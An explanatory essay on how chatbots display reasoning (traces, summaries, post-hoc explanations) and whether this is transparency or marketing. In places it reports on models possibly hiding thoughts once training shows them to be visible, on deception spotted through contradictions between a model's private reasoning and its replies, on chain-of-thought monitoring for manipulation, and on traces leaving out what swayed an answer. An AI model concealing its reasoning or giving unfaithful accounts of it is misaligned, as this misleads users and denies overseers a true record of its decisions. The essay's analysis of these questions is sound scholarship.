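# Showing an AI's Reasoning to Users: Transparency or Marketing

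## The kinds of text a chatbot shows as its reasoning

Since 2024, many chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude, have shown text labeled "thinking" or "reasoning" before or beside their answers. The companies that make them have presented this text as a way to understand and check an answer. Critics reply that it does not reliably describe what the underlying language model computed, and that its main effect is to make answers more convincing. A reasoning display, meaning whatever a product shows as the system's reasoning, can contain several kinds of text, though both sides often speak of "the reasoning" as if it were one thing. These kinds differ in who wrote them, when, and from what.

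### Tokens, chains of thought and training

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", "Paris" gets a high probability and "cheese" a very low one. Software around the model picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the reply.

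Each pass through the model does a limited amount of computation, so a problem with many steps can be too much for the single pass that has to produce the start of the answer. Writing out the intermediate steps gets around this limit. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, used 27 × 453 as an example in its documentation in mid-2025. A model that must open with the result has to get the leading digits right in one pass. If it first writes that 453 is 400 + 50 + 3, and then writes the partial products 10,800, 1,350 and 81, these become part of its input for later passes, and it only has to add them to get 12,231.

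A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer and feeds back to itself. A reasoning trace is the full, unedited chain for one answer. Researchers discovered the technique in 2022, according to Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* Models did better on simple logic and maths problems when the prompt contained worked examples or merely asked the model to "think step by step". A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a chain of thought without being prompted to. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first.

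The usual training method is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to earn more reward for good results. In the simplest version, the model gets a problem with a known answer and writes many attempts, each with its own chain of thought. A program then checks the final answers, for example by matching a number or running tests on code. Training slightly shifts the model's adjustable numbers to make the token sequences that ended in a right answer more probable and the others less probable. Over many rounds, habits that tend to come before right answers become more common, such as trying a second method or rechecking a sum. OpenAI similarly says its GPT-5 reasoning models learned through reinforcement learning to try different strategies and recognise mistakes.

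That scheme rewards only the outcome, so the model becomes more likely to produce a muddled or irrelevant passage that happened to precede a right answer, along with the sound ones. The companies do not publish their full training methods, and some training may grade the text of the chain too. Still, Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning model, told Quanta Magazine that the chances of reinforcement learning pushing models towards faithful chains of thought, which reflect what actually determined the answer, were "not very high".

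The model writes the chain of thought and the answer as one continuous text, with a marker where the chain ends. The chatbot's software uses the marker to separate the two, sending the answer to the reader and the chain to a collapsible box, to another model, or nowhere. Armin Ronacher, a software developer, remarked in *What is reasoning* (August 2026) that the industry had made reasoning traces sound exotic when they "really are just text". Some software switches a model's thinking off by inserting the closing marker itself, so that the next token is already part of the answer.

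### Five kinds of reasoning display

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "I missed my flu jab in October. Is there any point in getting it in January?" The chatbot looks something up and answers yes. A product could show any of the following texts beside that answer. The examples are invented.

| Kind of text | Example | Who writes it, and when | From what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | "Missed October. Season runs into spring, often peaks Feb. Jab needs about two weeks. Southern hemisphere? No, October. Instructions: mention our clinic. So yes." | The answering model, before the answer | The question, any hidden instructions, and the trace so far |
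| Reasoning summary | "Weighing the timing. I'm comparing how fast the vaccine works with when flu usually peaks." | Usually another model, while the trace grows or just after | The trace |
| Post-hoc explanation | "I said yes because flu often circulates into spring, so you would still benefit." | The answering model, after the answer, often because the user asked why | The conversation, with or without the trace |
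| Log of actions | "Searched: flu vaccine January. Opened: national health service, flu vaccination page." | The software that carries out the searches, as they happen | The actions themselves |
| Statement of intentions | "I aim to be supportive and not make the user feel bad about October." | The answering model or the summarising one, at any point | Whatever text that model has in front of it |

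The summary in the table leaves out the line about the clinic. Some loss is unavoidable because traces are long. OpenAI says they usually run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Anthropic says in its current developer documentation, *Thinking*, that summarising preserves the key ideas, that a different model writes the summary, and that the answering model never receives it. Such a summary therefore plays no part in producing the answer, and only the company has the trace to compare it with.

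People in the field don't always distinguish a trace from a summary either. In May 2026, a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine, "We have released the chain of thought." The magazine pointed out that OpenAI had instead released a "rewritten summary", which two human experts had produced with the help of another OpenAI model.

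Whether a model can draw on its original reasoning in a post-hoc explanation depends on a software setting, though the explanation looks like a report from memory either way. By default, OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 don't receive the reasoning from earlier turns, where a turn is one user message and the full reply to it. GPT-5.6 does receive it by default when it is available. Anthropic's earlier models keep only the reasoning from the current turn, while Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models, keep all of it. So if a user asks an older model "why did you say yes?", the model composes its explanation from the question and the answer alone. The same can happen with newer models if the user switches models mid-conversation. OpenAI's interface for developers drops the earlier reasoning when the new model belongs to a different family, so the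 second model has to explain an answer it did not write.

A model writes a new text when it explains itself, even if it still has its reasoning trace. If a reply begins "Yes, because", the model generates the reason with "Yes" already in its input.

A log of actions comes from software outside the model. The entry "Opened: national health service" appears because a program fetched that page. A reader can check such entries by running the search again, opening the page, or looking in the folder for a file the log lists as changed. The log doesn't show how the model interpreted the page. Products tend to mix logs with other text. In February 2025, OpenAI launched deep research, a ChatGPT feature that spends 5 to 30 minutes searching the web for a report, and described a sidebar with "a summary of the steps taken and sources used". Popular Science's *How to use ChatGPT as a personal AI research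 assistant* describes a panel with ChatGPT's actions, the reasons for them, and a list of its web searches. The model writes the reasons itself, so a reader can't verify them the way they can verify the searches.

There is no such test for the other four kinds. A reader can check the argument in a trace or an explanation by looking up when flu peaks, but even if the argument is good, the model may have reached its "yes" another way. Of the four, the trace has the best claim to show how the model reached its answer, because it came before the answer and went into the computation. Measuring how much it contributed requires experiments on the model, which a chatbot user cannot run.

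Statements of intentions are easy to overlook because they usually appear inside one of the other texts. OpenAI's documentation includes a sample request, "What is the capital of France?", and the reasoning summary that came back, which runs to more than seventy words. One clause gives the fact, and none of the summary explains how the model came up with it. Most of the rest is about manner, including a plan to add "a hint of that charm" and the sentence "I'll aim to focus on delivering a clear and direct answer". The answer was "The capital of France is Paris", with none of the planned charm.

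Readers can check some announcements because they describe actions. Several recent Claude models write what Anthropic calls progress updates, short notes between tool calls (requests by the model to run a search, edit a file and the like). In Anthropic's sample, the model first reports the cause of a login fault, an expired credential that the program fails to renew, and then announces its next step: "Editing auth.py to add the refresh call." A programmer can open the file to see whether the edit is there, but can't check a statement like "I aim to be supportive" this way. Anthropic describes progress updates as written for the person watching "rather than as reasoning", which sets them apart from the trace even though they arrive in the same type of container. OpenAI similarly has a "commentary" label for messages in which the model announces its next step.

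### What the main products show in late 2026

OpenAI does not release the raw reasoning traces of the models it hosts. Developers who build on its current models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, get a count of the reasoning tokens and pay for them. They can pass an encrypted copy of the reasoning back with later requests so that the model can continue from it, but they cannot read it. They get a summary only if they ask for one. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, users see a summary, and the summarising model also blocks harmful content. Users can partly control how much the model reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists thinking levels from Instant to Extra High, plus a Pro option, and the choices available depend on the subscription. According to the same help page, a response may begin while ChatGPT is still thinking, so its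 opening lines cannot rest on reasoning that came after them.

In February 2025, OpenAI made the reasoning text of o3-mini, a small reasoning model, more detailed. Jackson (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* that the change came soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which showed users its thought process. OpenAI told TechRadar that the raw chain of thought stayed hidden (*OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*).

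Anthropic started out more open about its models' reasoning and has become less so in stages. According to its mid-2025 documentation, Claude Sonnet 3.7, released that February, returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary. Developers with a special need for the full text could contact the sales team. Even then, summaries seem to have been rare. A comment in the forum thread *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* quotes the Claude 4 system card (the safety report published with the release), in which Anthropic estimated that only around 5% of thought processes were long enough to trigger summarising, and that users saw the rest in full.

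According to Anthropic's current documentation, the displayed text "is never the raw chain of thought", and no setting returns it. On Claude 5 and later models, developers receive an empty field by default and have to request the summary. A request for the model to write out its internal reasoning in the answer may be refused. The newest option, still in beta, hides the reasoning and shows only progress updates that the model writes for an audience, as a status line at each step. These rules apply to the developer interface, and Anthropic notes that usage differs by product. In under two years, the default in that interface has gone from the whole trace to a summary to nothing.

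Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, likewise does not publish raw chains of thought, according to Quanta Magazine.

Open-weight models work differently because their makers publish the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. DeepSeek's models are the best known. Whoever runs such a model receives every token it produces, including the trace, and decides what to show users. Ronacher notes that these traces can be long and confusing, which he thinks is probably a good reason to keep them separate from what users normally see. OpenAI gives developers the raw trace of gpt-oss, its own open-weight family, for analysis and safety research, but tells them not to show it to end users because it may contain harmful content or reveal the developer's instructions. It recommends showing a summary instead. OpenAI cannot enforce that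 advice when the model runs on someone else's computers, so the same model may appear with its full trace in one app, a summary in another and no reasoning in a third.

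## What the transparency claim asserts, premise by premise

Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), posted in February with the release of Claude Sonnet 3.7, makes the fullest early case for showing reasoning to users. Anthropic listed three benefits. Under "Trust", it said that being able to "observe the way Claude thinks" makes answers easier to understand and check, and might help users get better outputs. Under "Alignment", it said its researchers had used contradictions between what a model writes privately and what it tells the user to spot possible deception. Under "Interest", it said that Claude is often fascinating to watch, and that some of its researchers with backgrounds in maths and physics found the thought process "eerily similar" to their own.

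The post also lists downsides, one of which undercuts the first benefit. Anthropic said it did not "know for certain" that the visible text represented what was going on inside the model. English words might be unable to describe why a model does what it does, and the company's research so far suggested that models very often base decisions on factors they don't mention. Anthropic therefore said it could not base strong safety arguments on monitoring a model's thinking. It called the feature a research preview.

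*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1 five months earlier, said in its safety section that the chain of thought "enables us to observe the model thinking in a legible way", where "us" meant OpenAI rather than users. It added that, "assuming it is faithful and legible", the chain of thought would let OpenAI "read the mind" of the model. Users would see only a summary, partly for competitive reasons. OpenAI said it was partly making up for this by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas from the chain of thought in its answer. In the o1 system card that December, OpenAI (2024) called it "an open research question" whether chains of thought accurately reflect the model's thinking.

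Google introduced thought summaries for developers in May 2025 "for more transparency" (*Gemini 2.5*), and hoped they would make interactions with its models "easier to understand and debug". Basu Mallick, Kilpatrick and colleagues (2025) gave the same purpose in *Gemini API I/O updates*, and added that the summaries had also replaced the raw chains of thought in Google AI Studio, its website for trying out models. The release therefore showed some developers more of the model's reasoning than before and others less.

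### Record and justification

These statements conflate a record with a justification. A record is an account of how someone or something actually reached an answer. A justification is an argument for the answer, and it can be sound even if the answer was reached another way.

Suppose a teacher asks whether 8,051 is a prime number. A student divides it by one number after another on a calculator and finds that 83 goes in exactly 97 times. The student then hands in this proof: 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, which is 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), which is 83 × 97, so it is not prime. The proof is valid, but it doesn't describe how the student found the answer. Conversely, a student who writes "My sister told me" may be accurately reporting where the answer came from, but gives no mathematical reason to believe it.

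Philosophers of science have long separated discovery from justification. Hans Reichenbach coined the terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification" in 1938 to distinguish how scientific theories actually develop from their "rational reconstructions" (Aufrecht 2010, *Values in Science*). Nineteenth-century writers had already distinguished generating new knowledge from validating it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*.

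Whether a reader needs the justification or the record depends on the question. The justification is enough for a teacher who only wants to know whether 8,051 is prime, but only the record helps a teacher who wants to know whether the student can do the next one without a calculator. A proof is also unusual because its steps settle the matter and a reader can check all of them. Most questions people ask chatbots can't be settled this way. In the flu jab example, the trace included the line "Instructions: mention our clinic". An argument about when flu peaks can be good advice without that line, but someone deciding whether to book at that clinic would want to know about it.

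### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's output. A faithful text is a good record of that process, and a plausible text looks like a good justification but may contain a mistake that the reader misses.

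An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to reflect the program's reasoning. If that explanation is plausible but unfaithful, they say, it may be the worst case, because the judge will rely on reasons that had no part in the prediction.

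They also argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it. Anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation, so a reader's judgment measures only its plausibility. The remark that Claude's thinking is "eerily similar" to a physicist's own is a judgment of this kind. It may be true even if the model works in a very different way.

Researchers therefore have to test faithfulness on the model itself, and can do so only indirectly. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg add that no explanation will pass every test, since any explanation is an approximation that loses information. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model and kind of question,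 and whether it is faithful enough for its purpose.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, defines faithfulness more strictly than Jacovi and Goldberg do. It counts a chain of thought as faithful only if its steps are sound, the conclusion depends on them, and they disclose everything relevant that caused the conclusion. A trace that openly records a blunder is therefore unfaithful because the reasoning is bad, whereas under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition it is faithful, and useful because it shows the blunder. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition fits the companies' claim better, since a user who wants to see how a model works wants to see its blunders too.

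### The five premises

The companies' argument that the text on screen makes users better informed depends on five premises. The table lists each premise with an invented example of how it could fail in the flu jab case, where the chatbot answered yes.

| Premise | How it could fail | Which claim needs it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The screen shows what the model wrote | The summary drops the line about the clinic | Strong |
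| 2. That text mentions what swayed the answer | The operator's instructions tip the answer to yes, and the trace never refers to them | Strong |
| 3. The written steps produced the answer | The model would have said yes whatever it wrote about the flu season | Strong |
| 4. Readers understand the text | The reader cannot tell what "Southern hemisphere? No, October" is about | Modest and strong |
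| 5. Understanding it improves their judgement of the answer | The reader follows the argument, but would have found an argument for a wrong answer just as convincing | Modest and strong |

The modest claim is that the display helps users check the answer. The strong claim is that it shows how the model thinks.

Premises 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. Premise 2 fails when the trace omits something that influenced the answer. Suppose the timing of the flu season and the clinic's instruction both pushed the model towards yes, but the trace mentions only the season. Premise 3 still holds, because the season did influence the answer. If the trace instead mentions both, along with ten lines of deliberation that changed nothing, premise 2 holds and premise 3 fails. Barez and colleagues describe a test for steps that had no influence, in which a researcher replaces a statement with its opposite and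 judges it irrelevant if the answer stays the same. Here, a researcher could change "often peaks Feb" to "always over by December" and see whether the model still says yes.

Premise 5 requires readers to judge answers better after reading the text. This means they accept more of the right answers, or reject more of the wrong ones, without adding as many errors of the other kind. A reader who feels more confident has not necessarily judged better.

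The modest claim does not need premises 1 to 3, for the same reason that the teacher can accept the student's proof. If the text contains a good argument and the reader can tell that it is good, it does not matter whether the model followed that argument or even wrote it. A summary by a second model would be enough, and so would an explanation that the first model wrote after answering.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. People using it would make better decisions because the explanations look more sensible when the answer is correct, although none of them reflects how the system decided. The example satisfies premise 5 without any real understanding, so a display could help people even if premise 4 failed. But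 that help is fragile, because the next version might highlight sensible-looking words every time and users would have no way to notice. A reader who finds an error by following the steps does not depend on such a coincidence.

The strong claim needs premises 1 to 3 because each rules out a way for the text to misrepresent the process. It also needs premise 4, since a faithful text shows users nothing if nobody can follow it. Premise 5 is not strictly part of the claim, because a display could reveal exactly how a model works without helping people judge its answers. But the companies offer the view of the model's thinking as a reason to trust the answers, and that step also requires premise 5.

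The modest claim doesn't depend on the strong one when the text contains everything needed to check the answer, as with a sum or a piece of code that the reader can run. With advice, the reader usually has to assume that the text lists the main considerations on both sides. If the text omits an influence and the reader has no other way to learn of it, even someone who only wants to check the answer is relying on something close to premise 2. The modest claim therefore depends more on the strong one as questions become less like proofs.

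### How public statements slide between the two claims

Anthropic's sentence about trust contains both the strong claim, that readers can "observe the way Claude thinks", and the modest one, that they can "check its answers", and it presents the second as a result of the first. But readers can often check an answer without observing how Claude thinks. For example, they can check that 27 × 453 is 12,231 from the partial products, regardless of who wrote them.

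Google's phrase "understand and debug" involves a similar jump. A user can check an answer by looking at the argument for it, but a developer debugging one needs a record of what caused it, so as to change the right line of the prompt. Willison (2024), who builds software on language models, objected to OpenAI's hidden reasoning on these grounds in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. Willison did not want to run a complex prompt and "have key details of how that prompt was evaluated hidden", a complaint that a good argument for the output would not have met.

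Mistral AI's *Magistral* (2025), which announced the company's first reasoning model, makes the strong claim most plainly. It told customers in law, finance, healthcare and government that "Every conclusion can be traced back through its logical steps", calling this "auditability for high-stakes environments". It also promised reasoning "that you can follow and verify". That promise is more modest than auditability, because an audit ordinarily checks what actually happened and fails if the accounts are tidy but invented. Willison noticed at the time that Mistral AI was trying to make visible traces attractive to business clients. Trade coverage of Google's summaries used the same vocabulary; for example, *Google unveils Gemini 2.5 updates for enhanced AI on Vertex* (Mitchell, 2025) said the feature was designed to improve the "clarity and auditability" of companies' AI systems.

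The slide continued in 2026, when Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain of thought behind its unit distance proof and that "the model is reasoning like a human would". Mathematicians need only check the proof to believe the theorem, but a summary that two experts rewrote cannot show whether the model reasons like a human.

None of this has to be deliberate. OpenAI and Anthropic each published the caveat about faithfulness on the same page as the claim, but in a different place, so a reader who stops at the list of benefits sees only the claim.

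Critics can make the reverse mistake of treating evidence that a trace is unfaithful as proof that it is useless for checking answers. More careful critics treat these as separate questions. Barez and colleagues reject the strong claim but recommend continuing to use chains of thought for their "communicative benefits", which include letting experts verify the steps. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue against both claims, with separate evidence for each. They argue that the written steps need not mean what they appear to mean, and that showing them to people who cannot check the solution creates false trust, making those people more likely to accept a wrong answer than if they had seen the answer alone. They accept that a trace may contain passages that people can interpret as reasoning, but object that this may be accidental, so users should not rely on it.

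### When a display would be only marketing

The rival view is that reasoning displays mainly serve the companies that offer them. A fair version doesn't accuse anyone of lying or assume that the text is nonsense, and it allows that good information can be good marketing. For example, an accurate fuel-economy label helps sell an efficient car and also benefits the buyer who reads it. The label would be only marketing if random numbers sold just as many cars.

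By the same test, a reasoning display is merely marketing if it would benefit the company just as much with uninformative content. The benefit can be anything the company gains, such as users who trust the product more, return to it more often or pay for a higher tier. The test does not depend on the company's motives.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) says that people who receive an explanation from an AI system want to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it is correct. A system built to give plausible explanations therefore serves a different goal from its user's, and the paper calls the pursuit of plausibility "an ethical issue". *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) says that current language models overemphasize plausibility because of how developers train them. These points give reason to doubt displayed reasoning, but they don't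 prove that a given display is inaccurate, since a persuasive text may also be accurate.

An experiment could separate the two views. Researchers would choose questions that participants cannot easily answer themselves and collect chatbot answers they know to be right or wrong. They would randomly assign participants to see the answers alone, with the real display, or with a dummy display. The dummy would match the real display in length, tone and pace, but would use text such as "Looking at the timing. Comparing sources. Checking the details." that fits any answer, right or wrong. The researchers would then measure what the maker gains, such as trust and willingness to pay, and how well participants tell right answers from wrong ones.

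Measuring both trust and judgement is important because trust can rise while judgement stays the same. In this invented example, the chatbot gives 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong.

| What the reader sees | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts | Wrong answers as a share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 50 | 10 | 70 | 17% |
| Answer with a display that only persuades | 65 | 25 | 70 | 28% |
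| Answer with a display that informs | 65 | 5 | 90 | 7% |

A verdict is correct when a user accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. Both displays raise the number of answers that people accept, one from 60 to 90 and the other from 60 to 70. If a survey measured only whether users trusted the chatbot more, the first display would score higher, even though it made them no better at judging the chatbot.

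If the modest claim is right, people with the real display should reach correct verdicts more often than either of the other groups. If the display is only marketing, the dummy should earn the company as much trust and business as the real text does. These predictions concern different outcomes, so both could come true. Readers would then benefit from the real text, but the company would lose no trust or business by letting it get worse.

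The strong claim needs other experiments, and those for premises 1 to 3 need no human readers. Researchers can compare the summary with the trace, add or remove the clinic's instruction to see whether the answer changes and whether the trace mentions the instruction, and edit a written step to see whether the answer changes accordingly. To test whether users learn anything about the model from the display, researchers can also use a different dummy, a fluent explanation by a second model that has seen the question and the answer but not the trace. This explanation may be an excellent argument and may help people check the answer. One group would read the real display and another the second model's explanation, and both would predict what the chatbot will say when the question changes slightly. If the first group predicts no better than the second, its members have learned nothing specific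 to this model from the display.

The test could be unfair to the companies in two ways. First, users may enjoy watching a model work, as Anthropic suggested under "Interest", and that benefits them even if they learn nothing. Second, a short study could find that an empty display earns as much trust as a real one, even if that trust would not last. Someone who uses a chatbot every day for months may notice that the text never helps, and a programmer would probably notice within a day. A company could run a longer study on its own users, since it already decides which display each of them sees.

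## Why companies show, summarise or hide the trace

The first premise, that the screen shows what the model wrote, is the easiest to test because the companies have said publicly what they display. It is false as a matter of policy for the models hosted by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which all keep the raw text private, as Quanta Magazine reported. It was true of some Claude and Gemini products for part of 2025, and it is still true of an open-weight model if whoever runs it displays every token.

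### The decisions, 2024 to 2026

When OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, it explained in the announcement why users would not see the trace. It said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought, for example for signs that a model was manipulating a user. It argued that overseers could rely on the text only if the model had not been trained to keep it polite and within the rules, and it did not want to show the public text produced without that training. It did not say how showing the trace would harm the user experience. Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies training models on its work.

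OpenAI also discouraged people from asking the model to reveal its reasoning trace. A week after the release, Business Insider's *Don't ask OpenAI's new model how it 'thinks'* (2024) warned that users who tried risked a ban from ChatGPT.

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and showed everyone the whole trace. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, a June 2025 article in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, calls this "a hugely popular feature" that put pressure on Western companies. OpenAI responded on 6 February with the more detailed summaries for o3-mini. TechCrunch's *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025) noted that the earlier summaries had sometimes contained errors. According to Jackson, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, had written on Reddit that "showing all chain of thought leads to competitive distillation", but that people, or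 at least power users, wanted to see it, so OpenAI would look for a balance.

Anthropic went further than OpenAI that month and showed Claude Sonnet 3.7's raw thinking, for the reasons it gave under "Trust", "Alignment" and "Interest". It warned that the text would seem more detached than Claude's usual replies because it had not trained Claude's character into it, and that people trying to get around Claude's safeguards could study it. More speculatively, it said that models might start to hide some of their thoughts if they learned during training that those thoughts would be shown. In the rare cases where the thinking contained dangerous material, Anthropic encrypted that part and told the user that the rest was unavailable.

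As a compromise, Anthropic suggested in a footnote that it could train later models to be truthful when asked about their thinking, but not to reveal it by default. It has since adopted something like that default. In place of the model's own answers about its thinking, it offers a summary written by another model.

Anthropic switched to summaries with Claude 4 in May 2025. The only reason it gave in its documentation was that summaries kept the full benefit of extended thinking "while preventing misuse", and it did not say what kind of misuse. The change was easy to miss. In June, Asimov's Addendum still ranked Anthropic as the most open of the companies because it showed full reasoning, though by then only the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so.

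Google switched AI Studio to summaries the same month. It had already removed raw thoughts from its developer interface. Developers objected in *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's forum, and Google replied there that raw thoughts might one day become "a critical requirement of all AI systems" as models did more work during their reasoning.

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, so it could not hide the model's trace. Instead, it asked developers not to show the raw text to their users. For hosted models, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic provide an encrypted copy of the reasoning that developers can store and send back but not read. By mid-2026, Anthropic had stopped sending even the summary by default with its newest models.

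### What a rival can do with a trace

Distillation, the practice Weil was worried about, means training one model on the outputs of another. A company sends a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to predict the replies token by token. If the replies contain only answers, the company's model learns that 27 × 453 is followed by 12,231, which is of little use for the next multiplication. If they contain traces, it also learns to write out the partial products, add them, and perhaps check the total a second way. The company gets these sequences for the price of the queries, without paying for the long reinforcement learning that taught the stronger model to write them.

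DeepSeek explained distillation in its paper on R1, according to Asimov's Addendum, and OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of using it on OpenAI's models to build R1. Summaries are much less useful than full traces to a rival trying to copy a model, because they leave out most of the reasoning. Hiding the trace makes distillation harder but doesn't prevent it. A rival can still train on the answers, and Ronacher mentioned in *What is reasoning* that a recent paper had shown how to extract reasoning traces from closed-weight models.

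### How a second model makes the summary

In most products, the summary comes from a second model that receives the trace as the first model writes it. Google has the second model arrange the raw thoughts under headings, with key details and notes on actions such as using a tool. An OpenAI representative told Jackson that the extra step in o3-mini simplified complicated explanations, removed "unsafe" content and translated the text into the user's language. The representative said that the raw version stayed hidden because it was "hard to understand". Anthropic said that summarising added very little delay. It also said that the first few lines were more detailed than the rest, and that it thought this would help developers improve their prompts.

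Any of these steps can change what a reader learns. In the flu jab example, suppose the model wrote "Too late by Jan? Not sure", and then decided the season runs into spring. A summariser might shorten this to "Confirming that January is still worthwhile", which removes the doubt. It might simplify "often peaks Feb" to "peaks in February", which is a stronger claim. If it removes a passage as unsafe or confidential, the remaining sentences may show no sign of a gap. In Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic at least showed users a notice that something was missing.

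Summarising a trace quickly, while the model is still generating it, means condensing each passage before the later ones exist. The summary may therefore present an idea as a step towards the answer even though the model goes on to discard it.

A summariser can also misread the trace and add things that aren't in it. One developer complained on Google's forum that the Gemini summaries were "often just plain wrong", and blamed a smaller model for misinterpreting the main model's reasoning. That complaint and TechCrunch's remark about errors show that summaries can go wrong, but not how often. Google had already removed the raw thoughts from AI Studio, so other users could not check the claim.

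Without the trace, outsiders cannot measure a summary's accuracy. They can have one model summarise an open-weight model's traces and count the mistakes, but the result would not apply to the summariser inside ChatGPT. Any measurement might also soon be out of date, since Anthropic said that its summarising was "subject to change". Anthropic also said that the summaries preserved the key ideas, but gave no error rate. Asimov's Addendum pointed out that no tools existed for assessing how faithful the summaries were, and argued for giving business customers, safety researchers and regulators more access than the general public.

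### What developers lost

Developers also pay for text they cannot see. When o1 came out, Willison noted that OpenAI suggested allowing around 25,000 hidden tokens for requests that needed a lot of reasoning. Anthropic charged for a Claude 4 model's full trace, not the summary. At Claude Opus 4's mid-2025 price of $75 per million output tokens, a 20,000-token trace cost $1.50, and the customer might get a summary of only a few hundred tokens.

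The charge is reasonable, since the model does the same amount of computing whether or not anyone reads the trace. But the summary does not show the customer whether the model used those 20,000 tokens to make progress on the problem or to repeat itself. A customer who could read the trace might find that a much lower token limit would be enough.

The users who complained on Google's forum had mostly used the raw thoughts to find faults in their own prompts, so they wanted a record of the model's reasoning rather than a justification of its answers. One wrote that the traces had made them "feel like an engineer again instead of a LLM slot machine addict", and that DeepSeek-R1 was now more valuable to them than Gemini. Another had used the traces to find information missing from prompts.

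A third user missed the raw text because it had felt like "thinking together" with Gemini and had made using it very satisfying. That is a real loss to the user, but it doesn't show whether the text was accurate or helped anyone catch a mistake. Forum posts aren't enough to separate the enjoyment from the practical value, and the people who write them are unlikely to be typical users.

Google's reply in the thread acknowledged that the summaries were not "providing the depth and nuance you need" for debugging prompts and checking Gemini's assumptions. Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, defended the change for ordinary users. According to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, he called it "purely cosmetic" because it did not affect how well the model worked, and said that very few people read the thoughts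 in the Gemini app. Both positions can be right, since a few developers may depend on text that almost nobody else reads.

Another complaint, from the developer Goedecke, was about candour. Goedecke saw nothing necessarily wrong with OpenAI keeping its chains of thought secret, but objected to how it promoted the Responses API, a newer interface for developers, as faster, more flexible and easier. Goedecke argued that the API was really a way round a problem OpenAI had created by hiding the traces, since a reasoning model works poorly through the older interface if it cannot get its earlier reasoning back.

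### The unit distance proof

The proof that Bubeck of OpenAI discussed with Quanta Magazine shows what readers can and can't learn from an edited trace, even when experts do the editing. The unit distance problem asks how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a plane. Nine points in a line give 8 such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. In 1946, Paul Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points, with a limit of *n* to the power 1 + o(1), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The model disproved this by finding arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, with at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

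OpenAI (2026) published the proof in May with a paper by nine outside mathematicians and what it called "an abridged version of the model's chain of thought". People had reworked both the proof and the chain of thought. Alon, Bloom and colleagues explain in a footnote to *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that the model produced the proof in one go and humans then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the model had produced hundreds of pages, and no outside expert had seen the original output.

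The editing did not weaken the proof as a justification. Mathematicians checked each step, and one of them, Thomas Bloom, wrote that the original AI proof was completely valid. But several of the nine also drew conclusions about how the model had found the proof, and they based those conclusions on the edited text.

Arul Shankar observed that a "significant majority" of the model's thoughts were attempts to build a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. He took this as a sign of good intuition, a willingness to try long shots, a liking for constructions, or some mixture. The proportion may be right, but anyone who cuts hundreds of pages to a readable length is likely to drop failed attempts. If the editors cut more of the failed attempts to prove the conjecture than of the attempts to disprove it, the editing would account for part of that majority.

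Timothy Gowers wanted to know whether AI searches for ideas less efficiently than mathematicians do. He saw no obvious sign of this in the chain of thought, but added that a lot of extra thinking might lie behind each visible step, in which case the trace would not be faithful. The editing of the trace raises a simpler problem, because removing detours makes a search look more efficient.

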